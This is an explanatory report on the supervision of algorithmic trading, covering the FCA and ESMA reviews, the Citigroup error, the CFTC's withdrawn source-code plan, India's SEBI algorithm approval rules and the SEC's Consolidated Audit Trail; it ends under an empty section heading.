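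For its 2025 *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the FCA chose ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. It read their latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some self-assessments did not cover every part of RTS 6 and some inventories lacked details. Some compliance departments also knew too little about the technology, or had too small a part in the process, to challenge the traders.

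The review covered only ten firms and gave examples of weaknesses without reporting how common they were. But the rules had been in force for more than seven years, and trading was these firms' entire business. The FCA had also found in 2018 that firms needed to get better at identifying which of their trading was algorithmic. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that the FCA used attestations with two of the firms after the 2025 review. An attestation is a firm's formal commitment to make specified improvements.

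The interview study gives a more favourable picture. It drew on interviews in 2021 with 19 people, including 13 senior staff at investment firms and three regulators, and found that most firms had made their best efforts to comply and broadly supported the rules. Participants were recruited through professional contacts, which may have favoured conscientious firms. Even so, the study lists fatigue, cost pressure and risk limits set too high among the main dangers to firms' controls. An inventory can record that a limit exists, but supervisors also need to know whether it is low enough to be effective.

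### The Citigroup error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's trading arm in Britain, meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the order incorrectly and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European markets before the trader cancelled the order.

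The firm had no "hard block" that would have rejected the whole basket, according to FCA findings quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*. The trader could override the pop-up warning. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the PRA imposed a further £33.9 million, partly for breaking its rule that firms trading by algorithm must have effective systems and risk controls.

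Citigroup was known to trade by algorithm even without a notification. An inventory entry for its selling program could have been accurate, because the program seems to have worked as designed, as did the one that sold E-mini contracts in the Flash Crash. The fault at Citigroup was in the order and in the controls applied before the order reached the algorithm. The selling program was also the sort of execution program that some firms had wanted ESMA to treat separately from complex ones.

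The power to demand details of a firm's limits might have helped more, but only if a supervisor had thought to ask before the accident how large a basket Citigroup's system would accept. An honest answer would have revealed the missing block.

Nordic share prices fell suddenly on the day of the error, and ESMA and national supervisors later jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls. In 2024 they found that most firms had such controls, but that firms ran them differently and not always robustly. ESMA has since clarified that a limit a trader can override is not a hard block. When a program splits a large order into small ones, ESMA also expects the firm to check the total of the small orders against the original, to catch a program stuck in a loop. Knight Capital's router had no working check of this kind in 2012.

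### Outsourcing and machine learning

The 2026 briefing is guidance for supervisors and does not bind firms. In announcing it, ESMA (2026) said that national practice had diverged on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems.

ESMA reads the definition of algorithmic trading broadly. It covers a firm whose traders approve each order if a program has already set the price or the quantity. A router is still exempt if it only picks the venue, but not if it also splits the order. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. If so, knowing that a firm trades by algorithm has become much less informative since 2018, and supervisors would learn more from a list of the few firms that do not.

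ESMA also tries to define what firms should count. It defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, and a strategy as the decision logic, run through one or more algorithms, that pursues a trading objective such as arbitrage. ESMA warns that without a shared definition, one firm may put many instruments and venues under a single strategy while another claims to have thousands. The new definitions rule out the least sensible counts, but two reasonable firms could still divide the same program differently.

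Firms may also under-report because an outside supplier's trading software can contain algorithms that they have never thought of as their own. ESMA still holds the firm fully responsible for this software. The firm must understand and test it, and be able to stop it without the supplier's consent. This makes it clear whom to punish, but a supervisor would have to gather information from each firm separately to find out which ones depend on the same supplier.

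ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment and that supervisors check whether they do. It treats retraining a machine-learning component as a possible material change, after which a firm should consider new tests. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. This guidance gives firms a starting point for handling a model that retrains every day, which the German guidelines had left open.

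ESMA also says trading algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff need a general understanding of how they work. CMS points out that many AI tools may not meet that standard. The EU's AI Act does not solve this problem, since it does not currently class trading as a high-risk use.

A supervisor could not tell from notifications alone how common machine learning was. *Machine Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (2023), a separate study by the Dutch markets authority (AFM), reported that Dutch firms trading with their own money used machine learning in 80 to 100 percent of their trading algorithms. These firms had been required to notify for five years by then, but Article 17 did not require them to disclose their use of machine learning.

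The Dutch figure is surprising given other accounts, such as the British interview study from about the same time, which reported that rules-based algorithms were still more common and that many machine-learning models were immature. The difference may come mostly from what each source counts as machine learning. In many trading systems, a trained model forecasts a price and ordinary code decides what to do with the forecast. Some people would call such a system a machine-learning algorithm, while others would call it a rules-based algorithm with a better forecast. Firms filling in a notification form with a box for AI would face the same ambiguity.

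### Watching outputs instead

Many in the industry conclude that supervisors should not try to catalogue techniques. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of market participants, makes this case in *AI in Trading* (2026). The paper argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of a model's task, not from its technique. A crude program that can send large orders may be more dangerous than a neural network that forecasts trading volume.

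FMSB also expects practical limits on how far the inner workings of advanced models can be explained. It would prefer that firms monitor the models' outputs and put independent controls between the models and the market. A cap on order size works the same way whether the order came from a person or a neural network. A firm can also check a price forecast against the actual price, even if nobody can explain how the model produced it.

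The Citigroup error supports this view, because a hard block, unlike a description of the algorithm, would have stopped the basket. The interview study also offers some support, as it mentions a firm that changed its algorithm and controls after the FCA's surveillance unit raised concerns.

But FMSB's argument works best for one firm at a time. In one of its hypothetical cases, two large corporate bond dealers separately use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to set their prices. If the programs have learned similar strategies, both may stop quoting at the same moment, and prices may move sharply because no one else is there to trade. Neither dealer has broken a limit, and each one's outputs might look sensible on their own. FMSB replies that any highly automated strategies can move together in this way, and that firms' existing model checks address the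 problem. But a firm's checks cover its own model, and it normally cannot inspect a competitor's.

FMSB lists shared AI infrastructure, and models built with similar techniques or data, as possible risks to the whole market. It considers these risks remote at present because trading models work inside systems that people supervise. ESMA, writing in the same month, describes a somewhat less supervised market. It says some participants use techniques including generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. The order limits still apply, but they cap each firm's orders separately and don't restrict what several firms may do at once.

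A supervisor watching the whole market would see both dealers withdraw, but could not tell from their orders whether they shared a supplier, had trained their models on the same data or had reacted independently to the same news. To find out in advance, it would need to know what each firm's models depend on. The best answer to FMSB therefore supports recording shared suppliers, models and data, but gives little support for labelling every algorithm by technique.

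Alessio Azzutti, a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, would have regulators record more than that. His paper *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* proposes ranking trading systems by their AI methods, capability and materiality, and regulating the riskier ones more strictly. He argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are more detailed than those in Article 17(2), and that trading deserves similar treatment. He accepts that regulators would need to rank systems without legal ambiguity, which ESMA had found hard to do for complexity. Materiality may be the easiest of his criteria to apply if it means the amount of trading that relies on a system, because supervisors can measure that in money.

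## Registering each algorithm, from an abandoned American plan to India's rules

Two authorities have tried to oversee individual algorithms more closely than Europe's notification rules do. In 2015 the CFTC, which oversees American futures markets, proposed that trading firms keep their algorithms' source code (the instructions as programmers write them) and show it to officials on request. It dropped the plan in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which supervises that country's markets, issued rules in 2025 that require an exchange to approve many of the algorithms ordinary investors use before those algorithms can send orders.

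### The American proposal of 2015

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) reported that algorithms were by then on at least one side of more than 60 percent of American futures trading by volume. The share was almost 80 percent in currency futures and at least 38 percent even in agricultural futures. Some of the firms doing this trading, including high-frequency traders, used only their own money and had never registered with the CFTC.

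The proposal would have required such a firm to register as a "floor trader", a category left over from the trading pits, if it traded by algorithm and had a direct electronic connection to an exchange. These firms, and already registered firms that traded by algorithm, would have had to test their programs, put controls on their orders and report on those controls to the exchanges every year. The CFTC did not propose to number algorithms or approve them in advance. It included order routers, which European law partly exempts, because it thought a router could disrupt a market as much as any other automated system. Knight Capital's router had done so in the stock market three years earlier.

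Each firm would also have kept a "source code repository" of all the code it used in live trading. For every material change, the repository would have had to show who made it, when and why. Any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice could have inspected it on request, as WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) explains. At the time, officials needed a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can contest. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, said he knew of no other industry where the government had such easy access to a firm's intellectual property, according to DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015).

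### The objections and the replies

The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), summarises the 54 comment letters the agency received and 19 more from around the time of a public roundtable in June 2016. Many firms regarded their code as their most valuable property and feared that hackers would steal it from a government server. The CFTC replied that it had never meant to collect everyone's code in one place, that it handled trade secrets every day, and that officials who leaked them could go to prison.

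In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, Giancarlo (2016) was not reassured. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from one federal agency. A former employee of a banking regulator had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find them afterwards. The CFTC's own servers had crashed in an attack the previous week. None of these incidents involved trading code, but they make the worry about theft hard to dismiss.

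Some commenters also thought the rule would violate the Constitution. Giancarlo argued that a subpoena gives the owner of source code due process, because the owner can challenge what the government wants, when it wants it and in what form. The CFTC answered that registered firms already had to keep books and records and open them to inspection. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide whether source code should be treated like those books and records.

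Other critics doubted that the CFTC could read the code or had the staff to try. Roundtable participants said that code alone often can't explain why a program did something. An investigator also needs log files, the program's own record of its actions, to find out whether market data or a changed setting triggered them. Knight's accident supports this point, because nobody could have learned from the old code alone that a new kind of order was switching it on.

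Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the source-code provisions the most important part of the proposal. It argued that without them, regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". German surveillance officers had made a similar complaint, but a tag only helps officers ask better questions, which they might be able to answer by reading the code.

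Even some opponents accepted much of this. The hedge fund association MFA supported a duty to preserve code and a record of changes, and agreed that the CFTC should be able to obtain both when appropriate. AIMA, another fund managers' association, supported repositories inside firms. An archive was therefore achievable in 2016, and most of the dispute was over who could access it and how.

### The revision of 2016

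The CFTC made large concessions. It had expected the original rule to cover about 420 firms, but MFA calculated that it would cover at least 1,270 fund managers and advisers if just half of those registered used algorithms to execute orders. The revision covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, which the CFTC estimated to be about 120 firms. Smaller traders' orders would instead have had to pass through controls at their brokers.

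Staff could no longer have asked for code without the commissioners' approval of either a subpoena or a "special call", which the market oversight division could use after unusual trading without opening an investigation. Firms would have had to keep their code, the history of changes to it, and its log files for five years. But the requirement covered change histories and logs only if firms produced them in the ordinary course of business, so a firm that logged very little could have complied and had few records to show regulators.

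The revised definition of source code included settings, formulas and logic built into chips. It excluded the code of general software used to write an algorithm, after one commenter speculated that Microsoft might have to disclose Excel's code because a trader had used a spreadsheet.

The commissioners voted two to one to release the revision for comment, with Giancarlo against, according to FIA (2016). His best argument was that a special call needed a vote of the commissioners, just as a subpoena did, so it would be no faster and would only deprive the code's owner of the chance to object. The CFTC argued that subpoenas are usually used to investigate suspected offences, and officials may need to understand a disruption in which nobody has broken a rule. But as Giancarlo pointed out, the rule did not stop the oversight staff from passing the code on to the enforcement staff.

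He also asked for specific protections, such as a promise to read code only on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC described similar precautions in its explanation of the rule, but left them to officials' discretion. Writing them into the rule would have placed little burden on the agency and eased much of the worry about theft.

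Giancarlo also warned of a broader precedent. If the CFTC could demand code, he wrote, other regulators would ask for the code behind the iPhone or Tesla's self-driving software, and the United States could hardly object when China did the same. The Tesla example is less alarming than he intended, because crash investigators have an obvious reason to examine driving software.

Software from outside suppliers caused the most practical difficulty. Many firms traded with programs whose code they had never seen, and one supplier, TT, said it didn't show customers its code. The revision let a firm rely on a supplier's certificate that it met the standards for development and testing. The firm had to check that the certificate was accurate and get a new one after every material change. The firm was still responsible for producing the code if officials wanted it, even if the supplier refused. Giancarlo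 called this unworkable, and he was probably right about the code. ESMA's later guidance is easier to follow because a customer can understand, test and stop a program without owning its code.

### Withdrawal and replacement

In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw both versions. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also explicitly rejected three of their main ideas: registering more kinds of traders, obtaining source code without a subpoena, and prescribing detailed risk controls.

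Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, objected that the plan assumed automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, even though a person who types in the wrong number can also disrupt a market. He added that the plan would have fixed in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than 50 percent and exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did. This is a reasonable argument against prescribing controls but a weak one against archiving code, because the archive would have changed whenever firms changed their programs. Tarbert also described the plan as requiring firms to produce code "upon request", which fits the 2015 version better than the revised one.

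The replacement consists of three principles that apply to exchanges, not trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading, put controls on all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption. Its rules and controls are sufficient if they are "reasonably designed" for the purpose, in the words of the CFTC's announcement.

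Brian Quintenz, a commissioner who voted for the change, believed that every exchange already had such controls, so the principles merely codified existing practice. A critical statement that the CFTC (2020) published with the withdrawal also said the approach was not new, because an existing regulation already required exchanges, in general terms, to control these risks. Both sides expected the principles to change little, but they disagreed on whether the markets needed more. The final rule passed four to one in December 2020, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, supported it as "an incremental step", although he had voted against the withdrawal.

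The CFTC therefore hears from an exchange after something has gone wrong. It can still consult order records and subpoena a firm's code, but the principles don't oblige a trading firm to keep the version that was running when the problem occurred. The plan's requirement to keep it is probably the most regrettable loss, because the industry had been readier to accept it than any other part of the plan.

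In 2026 the CFTC returned to the subject because AI was moving into trading and financial advice. Its chairman, Michael Selig, indicated that it may write new rules, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. He expected many new tools that let people develop trading strategies through a chat window. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that in October he promised a "grounded" approach to finance run by AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, and asked the industry for its views.

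At a forum on 28 October, CFTC Chair Selig asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency on a user's behalf. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) recounts his example, a refrigerator that invests its owner's Ether. The agency is also building its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Neither his question nor the agency's AI project amounts to a proposed rule.

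### How India approves an algorithm

SEBI first issued guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012, when it was mostly institutions that used it. Retail investors, members of the public who trade for themselves, later gained access through brokers' APIs, which let a customer's program send orders straight into the broker's system. A broker could see these orders arrive without knowing what program had produced them or who had sold it to the customer.

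SEBI's circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (4 February 2025) sets out the new framework. A company that sells algorithms must first get onto an exchange's list of approved providers. The broker then asks the exchange for permission to offer each algorithm, and the exchange supervises the testing. If the exchange approves the algorithm, it issues an identifier that every order from the algorithm must carry. The broker needs the exchange's approval for any later modification.

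Unlike in Germany, the exchange in India issues the numbers itself, so it knows from the start which product each one belongs to. It must also have a "kill switch" that can stop orders from a single algorithm. If a popular program malfunctions, the exchange can stop it without cutting off the broker's other customers, so the identifier is useful during an accident as well as afterwards.

SEBI classes an algorithm as a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and the user could replicate it, as with a program that splits an order into equal parts through the day. An algorithm is a "black box" if the user doesn't know the logic and can't replicate it. A black-box provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst, a profession that SEBI already regulates, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again. Because the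 categories depend on what the customer knows, even a very simple program is a black box if the seller keeps its workings secret. SEBI therefore doesn't have to define complexity, a problem that had deterred ESMA from grading algorithms.

The rules are easier for investors who write their own programs. QuantInsti's *SEBI's New Framework for Safer Retail Algo Trading* explains that they need to register an algorithm, through their broker, only if it exceeds a set number of orders per second, and that they may share it only with close family. *Retail Algo Trading Gets Safer, SEBI Sets New Guidelines* (Yadav, 2025) reported in May that the exchanges' implementation standards set the threshold at ten orders per second.

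Ten orders a second is slow for a professional firm but fast for a person. A program that sent nine a second throughout India's trading day of six and a quarter hours would place 202,500 orders without registration. Because the threshold takes no account of order size, it protects the exchange's systems from floods of messages better than it protects prices from one very large mistake, such as Citigroup's.

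The broker bears most of the responsibility. When a provider's algorithm runs through a broker's API, the provider is legally the broker's agent, and the broker must handle customers' complaints and monitor the connection for prohibited activity. The broker therefore has a reason to turn away dubious providers, and customers have a regulated firm to complain to. King Stubb & Kasiva's *SEBI's New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading*, a law firm's commentary, welcomes the clarity but warns of higher compliance costs for brokers and financial technology companies.

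### A slow start and a loophole

The rules were due to start on 1 August 2025. Brokers and vendors asked for more time, and SEBI postponed the start to 1 October. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) changed the timetable again. Brokers that were ready started following the rules the next day, while the others had to meet three milestones, as NISM's *Regulatory Alert* (2025) noted. The framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, almost fourteen months after the circular.

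Published counts of the algorithms that the exchanges have approved, rejected or switched off are hard to find. The clearest sign of trouble came in November 2026, when the National Stock Exchange (NSE) warned brokers and algorithm providers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) explains that such clients may connect from a static IP, a fixed internet address, which NSE reserves for people who program their own algorithms. A provider that passes its customers off as programmers can sell them an algorithm that the exchange has not approved.

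Tech-savvy clients also lose protection, because they must sign an undertaking not to use the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to obtain the undertaking may have to pay a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000 (roughly $1,000), so it pays nothing extra for clients beyond the twentieth. NSE's warning does not show how many brokers have misused the category, but a penalty this small is unlikely to discourage a large broker.

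SEBI is preparing separate guidelines on AI. In October 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said it was finalising a tiered framework with accountability standards, data controls, kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). SEBI was also considering a "sandbox", a controlled setting where firms can test new tools. The guidelines were still in preparation a month later, when Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) asked who would pay when an automated recommendation was wrong.

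### What a learning system would do to each scheme

Under the American plan, trading firms would have kept their own code, and the CFTC would have known which firms to ask but not what they were running. In India, the exchange holds the list of approved algorithms and can act on it at once. SEBI relies on the exchanges to run the register, and the provider of a black-box algorithm keeps much of the detail about it.

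India also has less trouble deciding what counts as one algorithm, at least for those that companies sell. A product with a name and a price is easier to identify as a single algorithm than one part of a bank's interconnected trading programs, although a seller could still put several strategies into one product. The American plan mostly didn't need to separate algorithms because it would have preserved all the code a firm used, however the firm divided it.

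The schemes differ most in how they treat changes to an algorithm. Suppose a firm retrains a trading model after every trading day, about 250 times a year. Under the American plan, it would have archived a copy each time, or about 1,250 copies over five years, and carried on trading. The plan's revised definition of source code included the parameters used in trading, which would probably have covered the numbers a model learns. An investigator could not have understood the model by reading those numbers, but could have rerun the right copy on a log of the data it received on a given morning to see whether it produced the same orders. If the firm had rented the model from an AI company, it would have had no copy to keep, and the CFTC would again have faced its problem with outside suppliers.

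In India the same model would probably count as a black box, and someone would have to decide whether retraining changes its logic. If it does, the provider needs 250 registrations a year, each of which may be out of date by the next evening. If it doesn't, one approval covers behaviour that nobody has tested. An exchange could avoid this by approving fixed limits on what the program may do, such as a maximum position, and letting the model change within them, but its approval would then cover the limits rather than the algorithm.

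The exemption for slow, self-built programs rests on the assumption that few investors can write a trading program and that those who can will understand the result. Chat tools of the kind Selig expects would let almost anyone produce one, and it is unclear whether describing a strategy to a chatbot counts as using "programming knowledge". Thousands of people could end up running similar programs written by the same AI model, each sending fewer than ten orders a second, and none of those programs would need to be on the exchange's register.

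## The Consolidated Audit Trail in the United States

The SEC chose to record what happens to every order, whether a person or a program sent it, while German exchanges assign numbers to algorithms and Indian exchanges approve many of them in advance. The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail is a single time-ordered record of orders and trades in American shares and share options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. In 2012, the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' industry body, to build it, after SEC staff had needed nearly five months to assemble the data on the Flash Crash.

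### Following one order

Brokers and exchanges each report when they receive an order, pass it on, execute it, modify it or cancel it, according to the SEC's April 2026 concept release. Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, whose router splits it between two exchanges. The customer gets 600 shares on Exchange X and 250 on Exchange Y, then cancels the remaining 150. In simplified form, with invented numbers, the reports look like this:

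| Who reports | What happened | Codes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Received an order for 1,000 shares | A17, customer's code |
| Broker A | Sent it to Broker B | A17, R1 |
| Broker B | Received it from Broker A | R1, B52 |
| Broker B | Sent 600 to Exchange X and 400 to Exchange Y | B52, R2, R3 |
| Exchange X | Received the order for 600 and executed it | R2, X9 |
| Exchange Y | Received the order for 400, executed 250 and cancelled 150 | R3, Y4 |

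FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, joins the reports using what the trail's plan calls a "daisy chain approach". R1 appears in both brokers' reports, so A17 and B52 must be the same order. R2 and R3 connect B52 to the orders at the exchanges. The database then gives all ten events in the table the same number, the CAT-Order-ID. An investigator starting from the 250 shares bought on Exchange Y can trace them back to the customer's request at Broker A.

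The chain works only if both sides of each handover report the same number. If Broker B mistyped R1, its orders would seem to begin at Broker B, with no customer behind them. The older data sources often shared no such numbers, which is a large part of why combining them was slow and prone to error.

Under an arrangement that the SEC approved in 2020, the broker scrambles a customer's taxpayer number with a mathematical formula before sending it to the audit trail, which turns the result into a code called the CAT Customer ID. The same taxpayer number always produces the same ID, so investigators can see that orders at two brokers came from one customer without knowing who that is. They have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

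The 2012 rule gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report to the trail. The campaign group Better Markets therefore overstates the trail's speed when it says the SEC can use it to watch the whole market in real time, a claim reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). Next-morning records are much faster than five months, but they could not have helped anyone stop Knight Capital's router, which did its damage in 45 minutes.

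### Blue sheets and large-trader numbers

Before the trail existed, the SEC mostly asked brokers for records one request at a time. People still call these requests "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper forms brokers once filled in. The SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with an electronic format in the late 1980s, and the SEC wrote the system into a rule in 2001.

A blue sheet covers only completed trades. It lists the share, date, price, amount and venue, and for a customer's trade it adds the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. In the example above, it would show purchases of 600 and 250 shares, but not that the customer had wanted 1,000, that the order went through Broker B's router, or that the customer cancelled the remaining 150.

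Cancelled orders are the main evidence of spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to execute them, waits for the price to move, and then cancels them. An investigator who has only blue sheets can see the profitable trade but not the cancelled orders that made it profitable.

The SEC also assigns numbers to large traders. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC and give their number to each of their brokers. The rule applies whether or not the trader is a registered broker, so it partly fills the gap that Schapiro described in 2010. But each trader gets only one number, no matter how many programs it runs.

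### Twelve years from rule to full operation

Two earlier audit trails were also responses to problems, and neither covered the whole market. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to build one for Nasdaq-listed shares, which FINRA later extended to all listed shares. A 2000 settlement required several exchanges to build another for options.

The 2012 rule left the exchanges and FINRA to write a detailed plan, which the SEC approved in 2016. In 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases. FINRA retired its old system in September 2021, once it judged the new data accurate enough. In July 2024, fourteen years after the crash, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that they had fully implemented the trail.

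According to the SEC, the trail is now regulators' only source of order-level information across all markets. If the SEC closed it, investigators could not simply return to FINRA's old system. FINRA (2026) told the SEC that a consolidated trail was essential to market oversight, but FINRA is not a neutral source because its subsidiary runs the database.

### Ten times more data than planned

The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The trail collected 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total averaged about 611 billion events per trading day, more than a hundred times the number of records that SEC staff combined to study the Flash Crash.

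Options probably account for much of the growth. Dealers' programs have to requote options whenever the underlying stock's price moves, and a single stock can have hundreds of options. The SEC calculates that the public feed of options prices carried about 8.8 billion quotes on a median day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The cost rose too, though more slowly than the volume. The SEC had estimated in 2016 that the trail would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025, and then about $156 million for 2026. Dividing these amounts by the number of events gives an approximate unit cost:

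| Basis | Events a year | Annual cost | Cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | 14.6 trillion | $55.8 million | $3.82 |
| 2025 budget, 2024 volume | 154 trillion | $248 million | $1.61 |
| 2026 budget, 2024 volume | 154 trillion | $156 million | $1.01 |

These rates leave out what brokers spend on preparing their reports, and the volumes for 2025 and 2026 will have differed from those for 2024. Even so, each event costs much less to record than the SEC expected. At the 2025 rate, recording the ten events in the example above would cost less than two thousandths of a cent. The trail went over budget because trading programs send so many messages and firms pay nothing extra to have them logged. The current fee model charges firms according to the shares they trade.

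The 2026 budget is 37 percent lower than in 2025, partly because the SEC now requires less. In a June comment letter, Better Markets (2026) objected that the SEC had excused firms from creating certain records and was deleting all data more than three years old, although prosecutors generally have five years to bring a securities fraud case. An investigator who learns of a four-year-old fraud may therefore find that the trail no longer contains the orders.

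Better Markets considers even the larger budget small. The securities industry earned more than $75 billion before tax in 2024, and $248 million is about a third of one percent of that. The letter also multiplies the 202 securities and investment fraud cases sentenced in 2025 by the median loss of about $3.7 million to get a total of more than $750 million. This total does not measure the trail's effect on fraud. Many investment frauds never involve an order on an exchange, and the letter does not estimate how many of the 202 cases the trail helped to solve.

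### What investigators have done with it

The letter names three cases in which the SEC publicly credited the trail. In December 2022 the SEC charged Lawrence Billimek, an employee of a large asset manager, and Alan Williams with making at least $47 million by front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's large order. The SEC alleged that Billimek told Williams what his employer was about to trade, and that Williams traded the same shares first. To show that this happened repeatedly, investigators had to put Williams's trades and the employer's orders on the same timeline.

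The trail was probably most useful in the case of Zachary Stevenson, whom the SEC charged in December 2024 with making over $380,000 by spoofing thinly traded shares. The alleged scheme consisted largely of cancelled orders, and he sometimes spread his trading across several brokers. Blue sheets would not have shown the cancelled orders, and a single broker would have seen only the orders and trades it handled.

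In August 2025 the SEC charged Justin Chen and Jun Zhen with trading on inside information about their employer's clients on at least 13 occasions and making more than $2 million. SEC staff used the trail to help analyse the trades. Insider trading consists of completed trades, which blue sheets also record, so the SEC might well have built this case without the trail, though more slowly.

The profits in the three cases total about $49 million, roughly a fifth of the 2025 budget. These cases are not a full list of what the trail has uncovered, and surveillance also deters misconduct. But all three concern people who allegedly cheated, and none involves a program that malfunctioned.

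Better Markets begins its letter with the Flash Crash but does not cite any crash or system failure that the SEC has reconstructed with the trail. An example would have made its argument much stronger. In April 2026, the SEC asked whether it needed the trail for any of its duties and whether other data would be enough.

### Programs, futures and clocks

The trail appears to have no equivalent of the European algorithm identifiers. The codes the SEC describes identify orders, customers and large traders, not the programs behind them. An investigator who finds a thousand orders from one trading firm therefore depends on the firm to say which of its strategies placed them, a difficulty that German surveillance officers also had before 2014.

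An accident like Knight's would be easier to diagnose now than in 2012, because the chain links each customer's order to all the smaller orders that a router creates from it. Investigators could quickly see that a router was still sending orders for customer requests it had already filled, but they would have to ask the firm why.

The trail covers only shares and options on shares, so it excludes futures. If the Flash Crash happened again, the large sale of E-mini futures would not appear in it. The CFTC's records could fill that gap, as they did in 2010, but investigators could not use a CAT Customer ID to find the same firm in them. They would most need to identify the arbitrageurs, who trade in both markets.

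Clock differences also limit what regulators can see in the audit trail. Rules the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and clocks used only for manual orders within a second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two brokers' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds (100,000 microseconds), while the fastest programs react within microseconds.

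This matters little within a single order's history, since Broker B cannot receive an order before Broker A sends it. It matters more when an investigator wants to prove that one firm's orders provoked another's. If both sets of orders reached the same exchange, the investigator can use that exchange's clock to tell which came first, but the trail may not show the sequence if they went to different places.

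### Privacy and data security

The 2016 plan would have placed customers' personal details in the database, but the SEC narrowed this requirement in stages. In 2020 it stopped requiring Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and years of birth of American individuals. A January 2026 order made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners, companies and authorised traders, and allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete the details they had already collected.

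Investigators can still get a customer's name from a broker, usually with a blue sheet. The extra step is probably tolerable when a suspicious code leads to one account at one broker. It is a bigger problem when someone trades through accounts in other people's names, as Stevenson allegedly did, because each of those people has a different code and investigators can no longer search the trail for a shared address. The SEC is considering retiring blue sheets, but the change makes that harder because they have become the standard way to identify a customer.

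Better Markets says the SEC could have kept the details and protected them with stronger encryption. The SEC rejected that option partly because of the cost to the industry. The group also argues, correctly, that thieves can steal the same details from banks and brokers, but a breach at one broker exposes only that broker's customers, while a breach of a central database could expose almost everyone who invests.

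The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition to the trail's data collection, still considered investors' data unsafe after the January order. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reported in July that the group had cited an inquiry by the SEC's inspector general into leaked case files. The leak is a fair reason to doubt how well the SEC protects information. But if the SEC also removed the customer codes, its staff would be unable, as in 2010, to tell whether two sets of orders came from the same person.

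Some opponents argue that collecting the data violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Better Markets defends the collection by citing the "third-party doctrine", from a Supreme Court case about bank records. Under this doctrine, people cannot reasonably expect privacy in information they have voluntarily given to someone else, and investors have to give their orders to a broker. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person, and a record of everything a person trades is also revealing. A class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all. In February 2026 the court agreed to keep the case on hold until mid-July.

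### Who votes and who pays

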